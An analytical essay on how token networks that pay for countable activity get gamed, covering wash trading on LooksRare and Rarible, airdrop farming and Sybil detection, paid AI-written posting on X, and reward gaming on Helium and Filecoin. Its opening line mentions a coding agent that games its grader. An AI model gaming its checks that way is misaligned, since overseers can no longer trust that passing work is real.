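A coding agent that games its grader still has to pass a check on its work, but many token networks have paid for things they only count, such as trades, active accounts and social media posts. One person can produce all of these by trading with a second account of their own, opening a thousand accounts or having a language model write the posts. Participants then have a reason to keep faking activity until one more trade, account or post costs as much as it earns, and a designer can estimate that point before launch.

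### A marketplace that paid for volume

A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a unique entry on a blockchain that shows who owns a particular item, usually a digital picture. People buy and sell NFTs on online marketplaces, which take a percentage of each sale. In January 2022 a new marketplace, LooksRare, tried to win traders from OpenSea, the largest, by paying them in its own token, LOOKS. La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *A Game of NFTs*, give the rule for a trader's daily reward:

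$$R = \frac{a}{b}\times c$$

Here $a$ is the trader's volume that day, $b$ is the marketplace's total volume and $c$ is the number of tokens it gives away. LooksRare wanted real buyers and sellers, but it paid for volume, which people can inflate by wash trading, meaning trading with themselves or an accomplice. Someone who buys an NFT from their own second account keeps the purchase price. They pay only the marketplace's fee, which was 2 per cent on LooksRare, and the gas fee for using the blockchain, which is usually much smaller.

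Let $P$ be the dollar value of the day's tokens, $V$ the total volume and $f$ the fee rate. For a small trader, each extra dollar of self-trading earns about $P/V$ and costs $f$. Self-trading therefore pays as long as $P/V > f$, and volume tends towards

$$V^* = \frac{P}{f}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that the daily pool is worth 10 million dollars and the fee is 2 per cent. The pool can then support 500 million dollars of daily volume even if nobody wants an NFT. At that volume, wash traders pay 10 million dollars in fees to collect 10 million dollars' worth of tokens. The marketplace reports high volume and fee income, so whoever receives the fees has a reason to tolerate the wash trading. Goodhart described the same temptation for authorities that have to show they hit their targets.

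The formula assumes that many small wash traders compete. A large trader would stop sooner, because each extra trade dilutes the reward for its earlier ones. If $n$ equal wash traders make all the trades, volume settles at $(n-1)/n$ of the limit. Two would trade 250 million dollars a day in total and make a profit of 2.5 million each, while ten would trade 450 million and make 100,000 each. Wash trading is therefore most profitable before others copy it.

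The limit also moves with the token's price, since doubling the price doubles $P$. Cho, Serneels and Matteson (2022), in *Non-fungible token transactions*, note that LooksRare traders could also stake the LOOKS they earned to receive a second income in a form of ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency. If such income comes from trading fees, a wash trader who owns a tenth of the staked tokens gets back a tenth of each fee, which raises the limit in the example to 556 million dollars.

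### How researchers identified wash trades

La Morgia and colleagues examined NFT transfers on Ethereum from its start in 2015 to 18 January 2022. For each NFT, they drew a graph with a point for every account and an arrow for every transfer, then looked for loops that could return the NFT to an earlier owner. They found loops for 905,562 NFTs. Most of the loops had innocent causes, such as exchanges and games that deal with thousands of users. Excluding those services and other automated accounts left 305,314 NFTs, and excluding loops in which nobody paid left 13,156.

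The researchers then looked for evidence that the accounts in a loop were working together. They counted a loop as wash trading if it met any of these conditions:

- The accounts ended with no overall gain or loss, apart from gas fees.
- The accounts received money from a common source before the trades.
- The accounts sent money to a common destination afterwards.
- An account sold the NFT to itself.
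- The same group of accounts had already met one of the other conditions.

The method found 12,413 cases, and more than 68 per cent of them met at least two of the conditions. It misses anyone who always sells to a new account, because the NFT never returns. It could also wrongly include two friends who traded an NFT and had sent each other money.

Studies that use different rules to detect wash trading can reach very different totals. In *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2024), Chen, Chen and colleagues studied 285 popular collections using OpenSea data. They looked for rapid round trips, for sellers who sent buyers roughly the purchase price shortly before or after a sale, and for runs of private sales to chosen buyers. They identified about $8.9 million of wash trading, whereas La Morgia and colleagues found $70.5 million on OpenSea. The two studies also covered different periods and collections,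 so the gap doesn't show which method is more accurate.

### What happened on LooksRare and Rarible

The choice of method can't explain such a large difference in wash trading between OpenSea and LooksRare. La Morgia and colleagues classed $3.3 billion of LooksRare's $3.9 billion trading volume, or 85 per cent, as wash trading, although the marketplace had opened less than three weeks before their data ended. On OpenSea, which paid no trading rewards, the share was 0.5 per cent. Wash traders used 9,407 NFTs on OpenSea but only 534 on LooksRare, where they traded at much higher prices.

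Two accounts on LooksRare traded the same NFT eight times in less than an hour, for a total of 5,734 ether, or about 19 million dollars. They paid about 388,000 dollars in fees, or 2 per cent of their volume, and collected LOOKS tokens worth 1.49 million dollars, or 7.7 per cent, for a profit of 1.1 million. If all of that reward came from these eight trades, total volume on LooksRare could have almost quadrupled before trades like these stopped being profitable.

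A shortage of capital does little to prevent wash trading. The two accounts could use the same money for every trade, topping it up only to cover the fees. A wash trader without that much money could take out a flash loan, which is a loan repaid within the same blockchain transaction.

La Morgia and colleagues calculated the profit for every case where the traders claimed their tokens. The table also covers Rarible, a smaller marketplace with the same reward rule and a 2 per cent fee.

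| | LooksRare | Rarible |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with claimed rewards | 457 | 113 |
| Profitable cases | 365 (80%) | 107 (95%) |
| Average profit when successful | over $1 million | $31,000 |
| Average loss when unsuccessful | $3,400 | $1,300 |
| Wash trading as a share of all volume | 85% | 2.6% |

The dollar profits may be overestimated because the researchers credited each case with all the tokens its accounts collected at their next claim. If the same accounts had traded several NFTs before claiming, some tokens could be counted more than once. The losses were small because even unsuccessful wash traders usually recovered most of the fees. Wash trades lost money when the token's price dropped suddenly or total volume that day was unusually high, since traders pay the fees before they know what their share of the tokens will be worth.

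Rarible doesn't fit the break-even formula well. Its wash traders made 3.3 million dollars on about 1.2 million dollars of volume. If those profits came from the wash trades alone, faking much more volume would have been profitable, yet 97 per cent of Rarible's volume showed no sign of wash trading. Either the profits include rewards for other trades, or few people noticed the opportunity. The formula therefore gives the most wash trading that a reward can support, and the actual amount may be much lower.

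Wash trading to raise an NFT's price is much riskier than wash trading to earn token rewards, because the trader needs an outside buyer to profit. On three marketplaces without trading rewards, 65 per cent of wash-traded NFTs were not later sold to an outsider. Of the 4,126 that were, about half made a profit after fees.

### One collection with most of the volume

Meebits, a collection of 20,000 digital characters, accounted for 2.1 billion dollars, or about 64 per cent, of LooksRare's wash trading. Cho and colleagues found that two accounts traded Meebit number 17021 with each other 32 times on 17 January 2022.

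These trades made the collection's prices useless as a guide to its value. Meebits had the highest average sale price of the eight collections in the data, at about $342,000, followed by CryptoPunks at $114,000. But on an average day, the cheapest Meebit on sale cost 2.3 ether, while the cheapest CryptoPunk cost 15.6. Almost all the unusually expensive Meebits trades took place on LooksRare.

Some creators charge a royalty on every resale, which works like an additional fee. A 5 per cent royalty on top of a 2 per cent fee would lower the limit in the earlier example from 500 million to 143 million dollars a day. Any picture will do for a wash trader, so they would look for a collection with no royalty. That could explain why so much of the volume was in one collection, but La Morgia and colleagues did not test this.

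A collection's design can also encourage wash trading. NFTs in OG:Crystals gain new features each time someone sells them, which may make them more valuable. Chen and colleagues found two accounts that had traded one of these NFTs 24 times in nine hours at almost the same price.

### Changing the fee or the reward

The break-even formula shows what a marketplace can expect from changing its fee or its rewards. The table uses made-up numbers and assumes that real trading stays at $20 million a day.

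| Daily pool | Fee | Volume at break-even | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.5% | $2 billion | 99% |
| $10 million | 2% | $500 million | 96% |
| $10 million | 15% | $67 million | 70% |
| $2.5 million | 2% | $125 million | 84% |
| $0.4 million | 2% | $20 million | 0% |

Cutting the reward pool by three quarters also cuts trading volume by three quarters, but the share of volume that is fake falls only from 96 to 84 per cent. Wash trading stops being profitable only when the pool is worth no more than the fees on real trades.

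Wash trading's share of volume on LooksRare also fell slowly. Niu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets*, report that it stayed above 92 per cent from January to April 2022 and fell substantially from May, when LooksRare sharply cut its daily rewards. The share fell from a peak of 98.2 per cent to 69.5 per cent in January 2023. The study doesn't separate the effect of the cuts from that of changes in the token's price, which also affect the value of the reward pool.

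The effects of fees on other marketplaces are harder to compare. X2Y2 charged only 0.5 per cent and paid a fixed daily reward, and 84 per cent of its volume was wash trading. LooksRare's fee was four times as high, but wash trading made up 94.5 per cent of its volume over the whole study. This doesn't show that low fees are safer, because the size of the reward pool matters as much as the fee. La Morgia and colleagues found no wash trading on Foundation, which charged 15 per cent. They suspect the high fee was the reason, but a fee that high could also drive away real customers.

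Niu and colleagues class a fourth marketplace, Blur, as having no rewards, yet 30 per cent of its volume was wash trading. Blur is known for giving tokens to past users, so traders who expected tokens would have had a similar reason to inflate their volume. According to Cho and colleagues, LooksRare also raised its fees and limited how many tokens it paid out each day, but many users apparently kept exploiting the system.

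A marketplace could instead refund part of each trader's own fees. If it returned half, a million dollars of self-trading would cost 20,000 dollars in fees and earn back 10,000, regardless of how much others traded. Self-trading loses money at any volume as long as the refund, plus anything else the trader expects to gain, is worth less than the fee. But such a refund can at most make trading nearly free, so it attracts fewer new customers than a large pool of tokens.

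### Airdrops and the rules for receiving them

An airdrop is a free distribution of tokens, often to people who have already used a network. The organisers hope to reward real users and persuade them to stay. They can't identify these users directly, so they base eligibility on ledger records, such as how many transactions an account has made or how much money it has moved. *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023) reports that networks gave away tokens worth 4.56 billion dollars this way in 2023.

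People who use a network mainly to qualify for its airdrop are known as farmers. If an airdrop divides a pool worth $P$ equally among all qualifying accounts, and qualifying costs $q$ per account, opening another account is profitable until there are about $P/q$ of them. In a hypothetical 100-million-dollar airdrop with a cost of 20 dollars per account, that would be 5 million accounts. Farmers who thought the airdrop had only a one-in-four chance of happening would stop at 1.25 million.

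Networks often cap what each account can receive, to stop a few heavy users from taking most of the tokens. But farmers can get around the cap by using many accounts. In its 2023 airdrop, Arbitrum, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, gave each qualifying account between 625 and 10,250 tokens. A farmer with 100 qualifying accounts who escaped Arbitrum's checks for linked accounts could therefore collect at least 62,500 tokens, about six times the maximum for one account.

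Fixing the amount per account is even riskier than fixing the total. In a model by Yaish and Livshits, cited by Messias and colleagues, a fixed payment per recipient exposes the network to unlimited costs because farmers can keep adding accounts. Setting the total in advance and dividing it equally limits the cost, but each real user receives less as farmers join.

Some networks announce their rules only after the qualifying period has ended. Arbitrum, for instance, counted only activity before 6 February 2023 and distributed its tokens in March. The delay stops people from tailoring their behaviour to the exact rules, but farmers can still try to guess them from previous airdrops. On ZKsync Era, another network, one farmer used more than 20,000 accounts and created a fake exchange to try to qualify for tokens.

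### What recipients did afterwards

Messias and colleagues tracked the tokens from nine airdrops and counted how many the recipients sent to an exchange in their first transfer, which usually means they were selling.

| Airdrop | Accounts that received tokens | Tokens sent straight to an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Lido | 516 | 66% |
| 1inch | 43,806 | 59% |
| Optimism | 160,603 | 48% |
| ENS | 102,824 | 47% |
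| Uniswap | 221,087 | 44% |
| Tornado Cash | 5,474 | 34% |
| Arbitrum | 583,137 | 29% |
| Arkham | 64,724 | 20% |
| DYDX | 72,870 | 14% |

The researchers conclude that recipients quickly sold most of the tokens and that the airdrops mainly benefited farmers. But the share sold was above half in only two of the nine cases, and the highest figure comes from an airdrop with only 516 recipients. Selling also doesn't prove farming, because someone who uses an exchange every week may prefer cash to its token and keep using the exchange.

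Continued use of the network is better evidence. After Arbitrum's airdrop, active accounts stayed about 50 per cent above their earlier level, but transactions per account fell by more than a quarter. Arbitrum earned 1.96 times as much in daily fees as Optimism, a rival network, before the airdrop and 1.74 times as much by the end of the study. The only lasting improvement was in the value of the assets people kept on Arbitrum, which rose by more than 50 per cent and did not drop much afterwards.

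Messias and colleagues also note that other networks grew just as fast at the time without an airdrop. ZKsync Era, for example, overtook Arbitrum in active accounts within two months. But many people were using ZKsync Era in the hope of a future airdrop, so its growth doesn't show what would have happened to Arbitrum without one.

### Detecting Sybil accounts

Somebody who runs a thousand accounts usually automates them, which leaves patterns on the ledger. Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, studied an airdrop by Hop Protocol, a service for moving tokens between networks. They looked for groups of accounts that had taken similar actions with similar amounts. That alone was weak evidence, because honest users who follow the same tutorial would look alike, so they also checked where the accounts got their money. They looked for star patterns, in which one account funds all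 the others, and chains, in which each account passes its money on to the next.

Farmers can hide these links by withdrawing money from a large exchange to each account separately. Some wash traders may already do this, since La Morgia and colleagues found 737 cases in which exchanges had funded the accounts.

In *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from an airdrop by Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange where three of them work. Binance had labelled 23,240 of the 193,701 accounts in the data (12 per cent) as Sybil accounts. Its token was supposed to show that the holder had passed its identity checks, so these checks evidently didn't stop people from using several accounts. The model used features such as the time of an account's first transaction, the amounts it sent and the activity of accounts up to two transfers away.

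The model found 91.8 per cent of the labelled Sybil accounts, and 94.3 per cent of the accounts it flagged were Sybil. Across the whole dataset, those rates would mean about 1,900 missed Sybil accounts and 1,300 honest users wrongly flagged. Honest users would make up a larger share of the flagged accounts in an airdrop with fewer farmers. If only 2 per cent of accounts were Sybil, and the model still missed Sybil accounts and flagged honest ones at the same rates, that share would rise from 5.7 per cent to about 29 per cent.

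The labels may also contain mistakes. Binance identified suspicious accounts through manual analysis and clustering, took back their rewards and let the owners appeal. It treated its suspicion as confirmed if the owner didn't appeal or lost the appeal, but an honest user might not bother to appeal over a small reward. The accuracy figures therefore measure only how well the model agrees with Binance's decisions.

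A network can also ask farmers to identify themselves. LayerZero, which connects blockchains, let Sybil users who confessed keep 15 per cent of their tokens. If those caught without confessing got nothing, a farmer who cared only about the tokens would confess only if the chance of being caught was above 85 per cent, so the offer works best on farmers the network was already likely to catch.

### The case that farmers are useful

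Some farming may help a network. A new exchange is unattractive to honest users if they have nobody to trade with or borrow from, and farmers can trade with them and lend to them. Messias and colleagues report that in the model by Yaish and Livshits, a well-designed airdrop can use farmers to attract honest users who would otherwise choose a rival. Blast, a network that awarded points for depositing money and recruiting others, received 1.1 billion dollars in deposits before it launched.

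This argument depends on what farmers have to do to qualify. A deposit that other people can borrow is useful whatever the depositor's motive, at least until the depositor withdraws it. A thousand transfers between one person's own accounts help nobody else and may raise everyone's fees by making the network busier. The evidence for lasting growth is also thin. Messias and colleagues found no significant correlation between holding an airdrop and a platform's popularity, though they call this result preliminary. They also cite a study of 51 exchanges in which the market value of airdropped tokens grew as much as 15 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant against common benchmarks.

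They mainly recommend offering discounts on future fees, which are worthless to anyone who doesn't use the network, and making rewards rise with users' spending. But discounts for existing users may attract fewer new users than free tokens would. A network that needs deposits could therefore pay users who keep deposits in place for a set period, and offer discounts to everyone else.

### Paid posting on X

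Posts are even easier to produce than trades, because posting may be free. Kaito, a company that tracks what people say about cryptocurrency on the social network X, introduced a points system called Yaps for people who posted on the subject. Cryptocurrency projects used Kaito's leaderboards to reward people who discussed their projects. This kind of business became known as InfoFi, short for information finance.

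Kaito tried to reward more than the number of posts. Lombard's *Kaito Yappers*, a guide from one of the participating projects, lists volume, engagement, originality and depth as criteria. Lumiterra, another project with a leaderboard, told users that Kaito weighted engagement by reputation and could give no points to a post with too little engagement. A language model also judged whether the post was original and insightful. According to Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter*, a user's standing depended partly on having influential followers.

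People could still fake or buy each of these measures. The research firm Four Pillars describes users who posted AI-written "good morning" messages, tagged current reward programmes and paid networks of other users to engage with their posts. Using a language model to judge originality may not help much if posters use language models too, because they can rewrite a post until it scores well.

The break-even formula also applies to posts, with the cost of a post in place of the fee. If a post takes ten minutes of someone's time at 6 dollars an hour, it costs 1 dollar, and a campaign that pays out 100,000 dollars a month can support 100,000 posts a month. If a language model cuts the cost to 2 cents, the same campaign can support 5 million. The cost also depends on where people live, since a payment too small to interest someone in a rich country may be worth an hour's work elsewhere. The Defiant's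 *Kaito Plummets as X Bans InfoFi Rewards* cites data from the blockchain investigator ZachXBT in which only 26 per cent of the accounts farming InfoFi rewards were from developed countries.

On 10 January 2026, Ki Young Ju, founder of the data company CryptoQuant, wrote that bots had produced 7,754,367 posts about cryptocurrency in a day, an increase of 1,224 per cent. Live Bitcoin News' *CryptoQuant Founder Calls Out X for Targeting Crypto Content Over Bots* quotes the post, in which Ju blamed the bots for X's restrictions on cryptocurrency content. The figure doesn't show how many of the bots were trying to earn rewards.

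On 15 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would no longer allow apps that paid users to post. He blamed them for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). X cut off the apps' access to its data and expected the spam to decline once bots could no longer earn rewards for posting. Kaito's token had fallen 14.5 per cent when The Block published its report.

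Kaito closed Yaps and its paid leaderboards the same day. Its founder, Yu Hu, said the company had spent a year trying stricter eligibility rules, higher thresholds, filters based on users' social and blockchain activity, and different incentives. Low-quality posts and spam had largely remained across the industry, which Hu attributed partly to changes in X's algorithm and partly to competitors with lower thresholds or none. Hu had an interest in sharing the blame, but the point about competitors is plausible. A spammer rejected by one company can post for another, and X's users still see the spam.

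X could end the payments because every app depended on its data, and no InfoFi company had that power over the others. The sudden end also hurt people who had followed the rules. Cookie, a competitor that closed its programme that day, admitted that projects had already paid for campaigns and that it had promised rewards to users. It said it did not yet have all the answers. Kaito replaced Yaps with Kaito Studio, which Hu described as closer to a traditional marketing platform with tiers. A company that chooses its writers can read their work before paying them, but it can no longer offer the reward to everyone.

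## Paying tokens for wireless coverage and data storage

Trades, accounts and posts are easy to fake because they exist only as records. Some token networks instead pay for physical equipment, such as radios and hard disks, which costs money and can be tested by software. These networks can reward capacity, meaning equipment that stands ready for customers, or use, meaning service that customers buy. Use is closer to the goal, but a new network has almost no customers, so rewarding use alone gives people little reason to install equipment. Software can test capacity from the first day, but it can't test whether anyone will want it. Helium, a wireless network, and Filecoin, a storage network, both started by paying mainly for capacity.

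### How Helium hotspots vouch for each other

Helium's first network, launched in 2019, carries short radio messages from small devices such as air-quality monitors and dog collars. Members of the public provide the base stations, called hotspots, which cost about $400 each and use the owner's internet connection. APNIC's *Measuring a decentralized network* (2022) explains that a hotspot could earn Helium's token, HNT, by carrying device data or by providing coverage.

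The coverage reward depended on a procedure called Proof of Coverage. One hotspot challenged another to send out a radio beacon, and any hotspot that heard it reported this as a witness. If a hotspot is where its owner says it is, nearby hotspots should hear its beacon, but hotspots behind a mountain should not. Witnesses counted only if they were at least 300 metres away, which gave owners a reason to spread out.

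Owners can cheat because they enter their hotspots' locations themselves, and the only check on those locations is witness reports sent over the internet. Someone with ten hotspots in one room can enter ten addresses around a city and have the hotspots report hearing each other. Helium's *Denylist Beta* lists false locations among the known tricks, along with shared antennas, amplifiers, and attenuators, which weaken a signal so that a hotspot across the room seems to be across town.

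The reward also influenced where honest owners put their hotspots. Schwartz (2022), in *Embattled Helium is attempting a second act as a crypto-powered mobile network*, describes Max Gold, who installed a hotspot in a high-rise in early 2021 and made about $16,000 in a month. Gold found that hotspots earned more higher up, presumably because they could reach more of the other hotspots. But a location that reaches many hotspots may not be good for reaching customers' devices.

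### The list of excluded hotspots

In January 2022 Helium's community voted to let the company behind the network, now called Nova Labs, keep a list of hotspots suspected of cheating. Nova Labs programmed its own hotspots to stop challenging listed hotspots and discard their witness reports. Other manufacturers could choose whether to do the same. The company reserved the right to keep its detection methods secret so that cheats couldn't adapt to them.

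The appeals process caused the most trouble. According to Helium's *IOT Denylist Evolution* (2023), the list had a small but noticeable rate of false positives, and owners could ask volunteers to review their cases. Cheats appealed too, often several times for the same hotspot and with false evidence. The volunteers couldn't keep up, and some hotspots stayed on the list for weeks or months before anyone reviewed them.

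Some made-up rates show how this can happen. Suppose 5 per cent of 400,000 hotspots cheat, and the list catches 90 per cent of them but also 1 per cent of the honest ones. It contains 18,000 cheating hotspots and 3,800 honest ones. If the owners of all the listed honest hotspots and half the listed cheating ones appeal once, volunteers have 12,800 cases to review. At 15 minutes each, that takes 3,200 hours, about 70 per cent of which is spent on appeals from cheats.

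In August 2023 Helium replaced the system with one that produces a new list every week. Owners can no longer appeal the listing of a single hotspot, and can only challenge the detection method by showing that it makes mistakes across all the hotspots it flags. A hotspot that changes its behaviour comes off the list automatically within seven days, and entries that staff add by hand come off after 14 days. The criteria are public, although Helium may withhold the exact code.

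One of the new tests uses NASA's elevation data to check whether hills block the straight line between a hotspot and its witnesses. Another compares the witness lists of two hotspots by dividing the number of witnesses they share by the number of distinct witnesses across both lists. If each has ten witnesses and they share five, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. This figure normally falls with distance. If it doesn't, the hotspots are probably close together or passing on each other's reports. Helium also looks for hotspots whose incoming and outgoing witnesses match too closely, since variations in antennas and local interference usually make them differ.

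These tests are harder to cheat than the original procedure, because cheats can't change the terrain. But the threshold for the terrain test is three standard deviations above the network's average, and cheats raise both the average and the standard deviation. Suppose all honest hotspots score 0 and all cheats score 100. If 5 per cent cheat, the threshold is about 70 and the test catches them all, but if 12 per cent cheat, the threshold rises to about 110 and it catches none. Calculating the threshold only from inspected hotspots would avoid this.

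Helium describes the list as a stopgap. It wants to move tests that have worked well into Proof of Coverage, where they could reduce a suspicious hotspot's reward in proportion to the evidence. Hotspots on the list lose their coverage rewards but can still carry data, so a false positive harms the owner without cutting off customers.

### Helium's coverage and its customers

The coverage reward attracted equipment quickly. APNIC's figures show about 20,000 connected hotspots in March 2021, 250,000 in November and 400,000 by February 2022. Demand from customers did not keep pace. Schwartz reports that they spent around 6,500 dollars on data transfer in June 2022, and only 1,151 dollars in the 30 days before the article appeared that September. Even if the number of hotspots had stayed at 400,000, the September figure would come to less than a third of a cent per hotspot.

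People had spent about 500 million dollars on hotspots by then. To recover that over five years, the network would have needed about 8.3 million dollars a month from customers, some 7,200 times what it was receiving. The token had lost more than 90 per cent of its value, and Gold's hotspot was earning about 10 dollars a month. New installations fell from over 90,000 in November 2021 to about 15,000 in most of September 2022.

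Faked coverage doesn't explain the shortage of customers, because removing every cheat would have given honest owners a larger share of the tokens without selling any more data. A bigger problem was that the reward counted equipment without measuring how well it served anyone. In research published by APNIC, a device left in the same room as a hotspot for several days got only 73 per cent of its messages through. The researchers also walked through a city sending messages and found that a 300-metre circle around each hotspot was a poor guide to its real coverage.

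Helium's supporters could reply that coverage has to come first, because nobody buys a tracker for a network that doesn't reach them. The Helium Foundation calls Proof of Coverage an "unprecedented triumph" for getting hundreds of thousands of hotspots installed, and attributes the gaming to a few people. Amir Haleem, Helium's chief executive at the time, told Schwartz that the network was at an early stage and would need hundreds of millions of devices within a decade. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at Berkeley, doubted it would get them, because a network of volunteers' hotspots would always be patchy and businesses want to pay in ordinary money.

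A decade was a long time for owners to wait while earning 10 dollars a month. Still, the 2022 figures cover only the network for small devices, at an early stage and during a collapse in cryptocurrency prices. Nova Labs was already preparing a separate network for mobile phones, with different hotspots and its own token.

### Filecoin's proofs and its tenfold reward

Filecoin pays people to provide disk space. Each provider locks up collateral, commits storage in blocks called sectors, and submits daily proofs that it still holds their contents. It pays a penalty if it misses a proof. Providers with more storage are more likely to win the next reward. This system is much harder to cheat than Helium's, which relies on neighbours' reports, because the evidence is a mathematical proof about the data.

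But the proof is the same for a hospital's archive and for meaningless filler, and providers can earn rewards on sectors that contain no customer data. In 2020 Filecoin tried to correct this with a programme called Filecoin Plus. According to Filecoin's *Verified deals*, approvers (first called notaries, later allocators) question clients about their data and, if satisfied, grant them a credit called DataCap, which they can use for storage but can't sell. Storage that holds approved data counts ten times as much, so a 32-gibibyte sector earns rewards as if it held 320. The collateral and penalties are also ten times as large.

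The multiplier divides up the same total reward differently. If a share $f$ of all storage has approval, the average weight is $1 + 9f$, and each unit of approved storage earns

$$\frac{10}{1+9f}$$

times what it would earn if every unit received the same. Ordinary storage earns a tenth of that.

| Share of storage with approval | Approved storage earns | Ordinary storage earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times an equal share | 0.69 |
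| 50% | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 83% | 1.2 | 0.12 |

As approval spreads, the bonus for having it nearly disappears, but the loss from not having it grows. A provider still earns ten times as much with approval as without it, so it always has a strong reason to get approval. It can find a customer with useful data, but it is cheaper to pose as a customer, or pay someone to, and store data that nobody wants. The tenfold penalties do little to prevent this, because they apply to providers who stop proving that they hold the data, and useless data is no harder to keep than useful data.

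### Repairing the approvals

The Filecoin Foundation reported in *Announcing the Quality Phase for Filecoin Plus* (2023) that approved data had grown from about 50 pebibytes to over 700 in a year (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes). It had made growth its main aim and cut the wait for approval from weeks to days. Users were now complaining about abuse, slow handling of disputes and approvers who faced no consequences.

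The foundation set a target for 95 per cent of new DataCap to go to "quality" data. It planned identity checks for clients, sample downloads and a public record of disputes. But its definition of quality could include any legal content that its owner wanted on the network, so an owner who wanted only the reward could meet it.

By December 2025 the checks had become more demanding. Filecoin Foundation's *Fil+ December 2025 Monthly Update* (2025) describes a scoring system that rated approvers by how their clients and providers had performed, giving recent results the most weight. Approvers had to test whether public data could be downloaded. They also had to confirm that clients were paying for storage, preferably by checking a transaction on the ledger, or otherwise by checking contracts and invoices.

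Payment is better evidence of demand than an application form, but a provider posing as a customer can also pay itself. Once approvers have to check the ledger for payments, a network could have software count them and do without most of the approvers. Irene and Luca (2025) had already suggested something similar that June. They noted that Filecoin's rewards depended entirely on adding storage, and proposed rewarding payments too.

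### The proposal for equal weight

In early 2026 Reiers made a more drastic proposal in *Daybreak*. It would have lowered the multiplier from ten to one over 12 months, so that all new storage would eventually count equally. It would also have destroyed a reserve of about 283 million tokens. Reiers argued that approvers had become gatekeepers to the rewards, and cited community estimates that a substantial share of approved data might be impossible to retrieve. The network's physical capacity had fallen from about 17 exbibytes (an exbibyte is 1,024 pebibytes) in mid-2022 to 2.17 exbibytes.

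The fall in capacity appears to have been entirely in ordinary storage, while approved data grew. In April 2023 approved data took up about 0.7 exbibytes, or 5 per cent of the network. By the time of the proposal, one participant in the discussion put the share of sectors with the multiplier at about 83 per cent, or roughly 1.8 exbibytes. On that estimate, ordinary storage had shrunk from about 13 exbibytes to less than 0.4. A rule that left ordinary storage with an eighth of an equal share would be expected to have this effect, although falling token prices and more expensive hardware could also have driven providers away. The multiplier filled the network with approved data, but these figures don't show whether anyone wanted that data.

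The same participant pointed out that giving every sector a multiplier of ten would be a simpler way to make storage equal. Rewards are divided according to the ratio between weights, so giving everyone ten has the same effect as giving everyone one. It would also be quicker, because 83 per cent of sectors were already at ten. Under Reiers' plan, existing sectors would have kept their multiplier until they expired or their owners renewed them, which could take up to three and a half years. A newcomer at the end of the 12 months could have spent much of that time earning a tenth as much as an established provider with the same disks.

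Security was also part of the argument, because anyone who controls most of the network's weighted storage can take over its ledger. Reiers calculated that equal weights would force an attacker to provide 17.6 per cent more physical storage, but the same calculation shows that the collateral needed for an attack would fall from about 80 million to 61 million dollars. Kiran and Tom, in *Fil+ Multiplier Scenarios*, had earlier estimated that collateral contributes about ten times as much to security as hardware does. They favoured a multiplier of ten for everyone, based on simulations where an immediate cut to one turned a new provider's return from about 25 per cent into a loss of about 25 per cent over the next one to three years.

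They also warned that any form of equal weight would remove the network's incentive to store data instead of filler. That objection is fair if approval was selecting useful data, but much weaker if approval had become a formality.

By May 2026 the discussion had settled on a different plan, which would end DataCap, give all storage the tenfold weight and use part of the rewards to fund services (Filecoin Events, *Filecoin Incentive Reform*). The resulting proposal, Solstice, was accepted in September (Chan, 2026, *Filecoin Network 2026 Overview & Update*) and took effect on 19 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Filecoin Model Estimates 75% Drop in Daily Vesting-Related FIL Inflows*). New storage therefore got equal treatment, as Reiers wanted, but at a weight of ten.

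### Paying for customers' payments

Under Solstice, Filecoin no longer assesses what a sector contains. At the start, 95 per cent of rewards went to providers for capacity, whether or not it held a customer's data, and 5 per cent went to "service orchestrators", the organisations that bring in paying customers. Filecoin's *Solstice* (2026) explains that the providers' share will fall to as little as 50 per cent over roughly nine quarters. The orchestrators' share rises by five percentage points each time payments through the network's payment system, Filecoin Pay, reach a quarterly target. The first rise, to 10 per cent, was due in the first quarter of the scheme. The network destroys any rewards that the providers have lost and the orchestrators haven't earned.

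Chan reports that payments rose from an annual rate of 663 dollars in January 2026 to 59,327 dollars at the end of August. The number of payers rose only from 73 to 119, so most of the growth came from larger payments per payer. Jengar (2026) reports in *Filecoin (FIL) Onchain Cloud Hits Mainnet With 49 TiB Already Stored* that the paid service held about 49 tebibytes when it launched in March. That is around 0.002 per cent of the capacity that Reiers reported. These figures understate demand, since some companies sell Filecoin storage to businesses and collect payment elsewhere, but the gap between paid storage and capacity is very large.

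It also creates a new incentive to fake payments. Providers and orchestrators together receive about 21.7 million tokens a year, worth about 33 million dollars at the price of roughly 1.50 dollars implied by Reiers' estimates. Each five-point step is therefore worth about 400,000 dollars a quarter. As a hypothetical example, if the target were a million dollars of payments and sending money in a circle cost 1 per cent, an orchestrator could reach the target for 10,000 dollars, much as wash traders faked volume on NFT marketplaces.

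Filecoin's defence is a register of which payers count towards each orchestrator's total. Two separate groups must agree to any change, and anybody can recalculate the totals from the ledger. The ledger records payments but not whether the payer is an independent customer, so people still have to judge that, though they now vet a few organisations instead of every dataset. The network launched with a single orchestrator, which makes vetting easy, but the aim is to let anyone register eventually.

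### Choosing what to pay for

Each way of paying for equipment leaves a different opening for cheats, and each can disappoint even when everyone is honest.

| The network pays for | Cheapest way to cheat | What can go wrong without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity that passes a test | Fake the test, for example with a false location | People install equipment that nobody needs |
| Capacity that people approve | Pose as a customer | Approval is slow, or favours those with connections |
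| Customers' payments | Pay yourself | Nobody installs equipment before customers arrive |
| Capacity at first, then payments | Fake whatever triggers the next step | Rewards fall before customers arrive |

Paying only for use would have built very little, as defenders of capacity rewards argue. At 2022 levels of customer spending, a Helium hotspot would have taken over 11,000 years to earn back its price. But the networks kept rewarding new capacity long after they had enough to find out whether customers would come. Filecoin then lost 87 per cent of its peak capacity before its paid service opened, so much of the subsidised capacity was no longer available.

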